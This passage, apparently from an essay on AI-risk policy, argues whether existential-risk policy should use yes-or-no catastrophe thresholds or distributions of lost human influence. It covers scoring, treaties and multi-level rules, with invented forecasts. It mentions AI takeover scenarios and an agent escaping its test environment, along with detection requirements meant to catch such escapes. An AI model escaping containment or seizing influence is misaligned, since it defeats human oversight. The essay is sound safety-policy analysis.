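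Limiting dependence on AI has a similar double effect. A rule that hospitals must be able to work for a month without AI would reduce the harm from ordinary failures, and it might also make a dangerous system easier to switch off. But the rule would cost money every year, and if it slowed medical research, people would be able to achieve less. An outcome distribution would include those losses too, so it covers more of a policy's benefits and drawbacks than a yes-or-no estimate does.

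Preserving human institutions, such as courts that can overrule an AI system's decision, is valuable mainly in futures where AI systems have not already taken everything, so its direct value belongs to the second term of MacAskill and Assadi's formula. It may also affect the first term if courts can stop a company from giving AI systems too much power.

Other policies look much better on a yes-or-no test than they should. A single agency with a monopoly on advanced AI and the power to monitor every large computer might halve the chance of a takeover, from 8% to 4%, but permanently take a tenth of everyone else's influence in all the other futures. If losing all influence counts as a harm of 1 and harm is proportional to the influence lost, the agency raises expected harm from 0.08 to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.136. If losing a tenth does only 1% of the harm of losing everything, the agency lowers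 expected harm from 0.08 to about 0.05. Its supporters and opponents could therefore agree on every probability and disagree only about how bad the smaller loss would be.

All these calculations depend on knowing what a policy would do. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, doubted that anyone knows this even for the simplest aim. People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or to press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system. Describing the outcomes in more detail wouldn't tell them which strategy works.

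### The practical case for yes-or-no lines

A company either pauses a training run or continues it, and a regulator either permits a release or forbids it. An outcome distribution doesn't determine when to act, so somebody has to choose a threshold. If managers choose it in advance, they will find it harder to argue for an exception when a pause would be expensive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, for instance, leaves staff little room to argue. An instruction to consider the full range of possible losses would be much easier to ignore.

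Legal duties also need clear thresholds, because a company has to know beforehand what the law requires and a court has to decide whether the company broke it. The thresholds in the American state laws therefore refer to deaths, injuries and property damage, which investigators can count. Greaves reports a suggestion from Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, without terms such as "value", might have advantages. She doubts that it would help much in scientific discussion or in arguments between people with different values. It would help more in law, because an inspector can't measure a loss of expected value.

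Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on an outcome to prevent than on a ranking of futures. The American, Chinese and Russian governments have very different ideas of a good society, but each has reason to avoid human extinction. A treaty against building systems that might cause it would not require them to settle how much influence citizens, officials and companies should keep, a question they would have to discuss to pursue MacAskill and Assadi's wider aims.

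Yes-or-no events also make forecasts easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 15% to an event that happened would score (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. Statisticians can score a distribution by adding up the Brier scores for several thresholds. Suppose the forecaster gave a 30% chance of losing at least a tenth of human influence, 15% for at least half and 8% for at least nine tenths. If the loss turned out to be 60%, the total would be 0.49 + 0.72 + 0.01 = 1.22. If there were no loss, the total would be 0.12.

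The arithmetic of scoring a forecast is easy, but judges would have to agree that the loss of influence was 60%, and there is no accepted way to measure influence. A complete takeover would be much easier to recognise, though there might be no one left to score the forecasts. The best events for testing forecasters are probably small and concrete, such as an AI agent causing a hospital to close for a day. Forecasters can learn from these events within a few years, and a distribution gives them a reason to forecast them.

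Public warnings have to be simple. "There is a one in ten chance that AI systems take over" is easier to remember and repeat than an exceedance curve. Weather services estimate many possible storms, then issue a warning when the danger passes a set level. But a simple warning can mislead people who don't know what it measures. Atlantic hurricane categories depend only on wind speed, although water causes most of the deaths, so a low category can make people underestimate a storm that will flood their homes.

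### Estimating a distribution and setting several cuts

An official could try to keep the advantages of both approaches by estimating a distribution and choosing a different action for each of several levels of loss. For example, she might order audits of how much institutions depend on AI if the chance of losing at least a tenth of human influence by 2050 exceeds 20%. She might also limit what government offices may delegate to AI if the chance of losing at least half exceeds 5%, and pause the development of more capable systems if the chance of losing at least nine tenths exceeds 1%. The table applies these rules to three invented forecasts.

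| Forecast | At least a tenth | At least half | At least nine tenths | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing danger | 2% | 2% | 2% | Pause |
| Slow drift | 40% | 15% | 0.5% | Audits and limits on delegation |
| Low danger | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | None |

If she used only the rule for nine tenths, she would do nothing about the slow drift, just as in the low-danger forecast. She would also do nothing in the all-or-nothing case if she used only the rule for a tenth, since that case would look like the safest of the three. Three thresholds are enough to distinguish the forecasts, and each rule is still a clear instruction.

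The weak point is the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose that random errors typically make an estimate too high or too low by a factor of two. If the true chance of a near-total loss is 0.8%, the estimate will exceed 1% about 37% of the time and cause an unnecessary pause. If the true chance is 2%, the estimate will fall below 1% about 16% of the time, and a necessary pause won't happen. Actual estimates are probably less accurate than this, given how far apart the experts and superforecasters were in FRI's 2022 tournament. A company that estimated its own risk would also have a strong incentive to arrive at a figure just under 1%.

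It would be safer to tie the actions to things inspectors can observe, and to use the distribution to set the thresholds. Inspectors could test how many days a hospital can operate without AI, or how long a developer takes to notice that an agent has left its test environment. Analysts might estimate with a causal model that detection within a day prevents most serious losses and detection after a month prevents few. Legislators could then require detection within a day, and companies would know what to do without agreeing on the probability of a takeover.

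The lines should also match real changes in what people can do. A paper by MacAskill considered catastrophes that would set civilisation back at least 100 years, after which people might have to face the dangers of building advanced AI again. Cotton-Barratt suggested that ten years might be a better threshold, because a setback of that size could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period and seemed more likely. Another commenter proposed asking whether society had lost all its safe superintelligent systems, instead of counting years. MacAskill agreed that treating alignment as either solved or unsolved was a simplification, since a catastrophe that struck when alignment was half solved would also be very serious.

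Rules with several thresholds need a way to prevent constant switching. If an office's measured dependence on AI moved back and forth across a threshold every few months, managers would keep dismissing and rehiring the same people. Legislators could set a stricter level for lifting a restriction than for imposing it. For example, an office that could no longer work for 20 days without AI might have to reduce its use, and be allowed to expand it again only after showing that it could work for 30 days without AI.
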